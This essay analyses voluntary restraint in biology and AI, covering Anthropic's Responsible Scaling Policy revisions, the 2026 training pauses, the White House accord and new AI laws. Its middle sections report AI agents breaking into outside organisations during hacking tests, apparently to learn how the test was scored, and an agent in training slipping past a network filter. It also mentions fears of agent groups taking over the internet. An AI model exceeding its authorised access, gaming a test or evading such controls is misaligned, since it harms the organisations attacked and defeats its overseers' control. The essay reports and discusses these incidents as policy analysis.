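| Mirror life, since 2024 | Nobody yet, and few laboratories are close | Mostly public funders and foundations | Very little so far | No known breach |
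| DNA screening | Any manufacturer in the world | Paying customers | Lost orders | Many companies screen, others do not |

Limits have held best in small communities whose members depend on the same funders and journals and lose little by waiting. In a small field, colleagues are likely to hear about forbidden work, and a funder can stop it before it starts. Journals can do less about someone who has already done the damage, as He Jiankui had, but by refusing to publish such work they remove part of the reward for trying. When researchers lose little by waiting, G is small, so even a modest M can be enough.

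Five cases cannot prove that these conditions cause restraint, and a pattern is easy to find once the results are known. But Maas reaches a similar list from different examples. He finds that restraint was more likely when a technology had a long and uncertain path to success with nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it.

These conditions can also disappear. BBC Science Focus reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that laboratories had already built several of its basic parts, including enzymes. Because researchers value mirror molecules as possible drugs, they will probably keep making these parts without intending to build an organism. If building a mirror cell later took only a small further step, more people could take it, and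 each would have less work to do in secret. The norm would then have to restrain people who took no part in the original agreement.

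## Limits that AI developers have set on themselves

Biologists gave up little by agreeing not to build mirror bacteria, and most of the researchers at Asilomar expected to resume their experiments soon. The companies that build the most advanced AI have more to lose by waiting. Customers can switch to a rival's model in days, investors expect rapid growth, and many American politicians see AI as a contest with China. These companies have still set limits on themselves, and in 2026 two of the leading ones stopped some of their work.

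A company may hold back out of conviction, but it may also do so to protect its reputation, to avoid regulation and lawsuits, or because the product isn't ready to sell.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to adopt stricter safeguards before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models became too capable for the safeguards.

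Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seems to have changed what the company did. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing staff to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company began using these filters in May 2025 under the policy's stricter standard. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0, which no longer includes the pledge to pause. The company gave three main reasons:

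- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out before the results.
- Governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. The research institute RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

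*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports two more of the company's arguments. The first is that less careful developers would take the lead if Anthropic stopped while others continued. The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections whatever its competitors do. It lists stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry, sets itself public but non-binding goals, and publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

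People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The first version of its policy already let it loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy. He concedes that people easily got the impression that it was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A reader of the LessWrong copy replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

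In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he prefers an open retreat to a secret breach later. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to a similar view. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic mostly judges its own progress.

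In the decision model, a public pledge raises R, because breaking it is embarrassing. That matters even if a company's current leaders are sincere, since their successors may not be. By dropping the pledge, Anthropic made it less embarrassing to continue if its safeguards were inadequate.

Before version 3.0, Anthropic started with strict standards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker standards and will adopt stricter ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Both policies resemble the behaviour of players in public-goods games who contribute if others do. But if every company starts with weak standards and waits for the others to adopt stricter ones, none of them will, even if they would all prefer strict standards for everyone.

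### Pauses and delays in 2026

Later that year, some AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' systems, and the companies had to decide what to do about them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

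OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their own work. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

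OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

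On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training that gives a model its basic abilities. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

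*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of how much of its lead a company would lose by pausing. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause would use up almost half of a three-month lead over the nearest American rival, or about an eighth of a one-year lead over the best Chinese developer.

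### Why the companies stopped

Prudence could explain most of what OpenAI did. A company whose software breaks into other people's computers has good reason to stop it even if nobody there feels guilty, because victims may sue and prosecutors may investigate. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also made commercial sense, because few businesses would want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions.

OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about a joint voluntary pause around the time the company stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. A pause in training can free chips for paying customers. But the September pause also stopped some uses of OpenAI's best models, and the company says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

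Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of conviction, because Amodei says no incident or credible concern about one prompted it. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. It fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

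But the delay also served Anthropic's interests. It was partly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are among the company's most valuable property. Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei announced the delay in an essay asking for new laws, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so he had reason to want to impress both legislators and investors.

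Amodei uses reputation deliberately, which makes his motives harder to separate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, Anthropic's convictions can influence its rivals through their fear of losing staff, but Anthropic also gains from looking careful, whether or not its leaders would be careful in private.

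Fear of regulation is a weaker explanation for the November delay, since Amodei was asking for more regulation. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he had already argued in June that governments should be able to stop dangerous models, which could include his own. A company may still ask for rules to influence them or to burden its competitors.

Outsiders cannot tell from the public record which motive mattered most. They know the original training date only from the company that postponed it, and they cannot know what its leaders would have done without the publicity. The record also leaves out dangerous projects that companies dropped and safeguards they skipped without saying so. Better evidence would be a company keeping to a limit that hurt its business after a rival had overtaken it, or internal documents about a limit it never advertised.

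### Attempts to create a shared norm

A company that holds back protects the public only from its own models, so several groups have tried to persuade the whole industry. The broadest appeal was the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research group. It calls for a ban on AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it.

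Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. None of the people it names runs a leading AI developer. The campaign won wide support but did not persuade what Finnemore and Sikkink would call the critical actors, those who would have to stop.

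The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% don't want a race to superintelligence, which goes beyond the poll's finding that 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Someone who wants more regulation may still want America to develop superintelligence first.

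Pressure then came from inside the industry, as Baum and Miller had hoped or predicted in different ways. In July 2026, employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so their employers have reason to listen even to those with no authority.

Amodei took up the same phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The essay argues that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Amodei had changed his mind about the pace because AI was speeding up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly controlled agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet.

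He proposed three steps, which he did not think had to happen in order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

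The second step could conflict with competition law, which usually stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products because such agreements tend to hurt customers. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. A law that protects customers may therefore also prevent companies from adopting a norm of restraint together.

Amodei's rivals mostly agreed in public. Altman promised to match his commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman thought the drawbacks worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, which is an argument about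 reputation. He also made clear that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model.

The commitment on evaluators was the easiest of these promises to check, and the companies have kept it only in part. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the access evaluators have been given but thinks it falls short of what employees have, largely because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Drug companies also cited trade secrets when they objected to inspections under the biological weapons treaty.

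On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

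A promise morally binds only people who feel bound by it, but a company that has signed the accord beside the president will probably find it more embarrassing to ignore. The accord may therefore raise R even if it leaves M unchanged. It would still depend on every signatory keeping its promises, and Chinese developers did not sign it. If each of the six signatories had a 95% chance of keeping its promises in a given year, independently of the others, there would be a 26% chance that at least one broke them.

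### Laws for AI developers

The leading companies do not claim that voluntary limits are enough. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei thinks one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, and he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published in November, proposes shared standards and limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI wants these standards partly so that developers who take time over safety don't lose out to those who don't. American DNA manufacturers asked Congress for a screening law for the same reason.

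Amodei's proposal shows how far competition may limit what a company will do alone. He wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, less than a quarter as long, though the two rules may not cover exactly the same models. Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

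In the European Union, binding rules already require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models, order changes, take a model off the European market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

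Meta's response to the European rules in 2025 shows how a law differs from a voluntary norm. The company refused to sign the code of practice that explains how to comply, but the duties in the law apply to it anyway. By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short to show how it would treat a major company that refused to cooperate.

American states have acted before Congress. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a law on audits. The California law turns a company's own promises into legal duties, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion from investors, about 80,000 times that amount. A company of that size could easily see the fine as a price, as the parents in Haifa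 may have seen theirs, and would probably worry more about public exposure.

These laws grew partly out of the voluntary policies. Anthropic thinks, as do Williams and Freund, that the companies' frameworks helped inform the rules in California, New York and Europe. Legislators could copy a norm that a few companies had adopted first and apply it to companies that had never accepted it.

Turning a promise into a legal duty also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy but wrote a separate document to comply with the law. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that a company can write one version for the regulator and another that it takes seriously. He supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that officials could easily write a requirement that a reluctant company couldn't satisfy with paperwork. Coeckelbergh had the same worry about engineers and safety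 codes.

Opponents of stricter rules argue that such rules would let China take the lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it defeats itself. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and argues that a country gains little by giving up safety to extend a lead that disappears so quickly. But a small gap is also why companies fear a pause, because a close competitor can overtake them. Abiri's figures weaken the case for racing, but they don't show that one country could safely stop alone.

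### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

People on several sides of this debate compare AI with nuclear weapons. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes the comparison in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* to argue for a ban. He thinks the danger is similar in scale but harder to control, because superintelligent AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, could copy itself or resist being switched off. He also argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. That is true if leaders believe the technology would be uncontrollable, but a government that expected to control it might see a decisive advantage in building it.

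*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. According to these works, both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could cause harm on a global scale. The works also describe large differences. AI is mostly software, has uses throughout the economy, is developed mainly by private companies, and changes faster than institutions can respond. There has also been no AI disaster like Hiroshima to convince everyone of the danger.

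Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences because it gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and its failures serve as warnings. One work in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, so rivals would probably also reject an AI treaty that locked in one country's lead. Another uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that secrecy will not keep competitors far behind.

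The review shows how scholars use the comparison but does not test whether their lessons are correct. Hatz included only works that drew lessons from a nuclear case, so people who think the comparison is useless are probably underrepresented. Most of the works focus more on treaties, strategy and regulation than on what leaders believe is right.

The nuclear taboo is the weakest comparison for norms on AI, though it is the one people make most often. It forbids using a weapon that governments hope never to use, whereas AI developers want people to use their models every day. Any breach of the taboo would be obvious to the world, but training a new model, which may be the dangerous step, can be done inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Countries also did not give up a profitable product when they stopped testing nuclear weapons.

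The moratorium on nuclear tests more closely resembles the pauses of 2026. Both limit development, no authority can force the strongest participants to comply, and any participant is likely to resume if it suspects that others have. AI does not yet have an equivalent of the stations that detect nuclear explosions, although embedded evaluators could do some of this monitoring inside companies that admit them.

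The most promising lesson for enforcement is to control chips as governments control uranium, and the MIRI treaty depends on this. One author in Hatz's review thinks it could make verification about as manageable as it has been for nuclear arms control. Others point out that chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones would be harder for inspectors to detect. They also note that a trained model has no nuclear equivalent, because anyone who obtains its weights can copy them. South Africa could dismantle its six bombs and show inspectors the records, but a company that regretted publishing a dangerous model could delete only its own copy.
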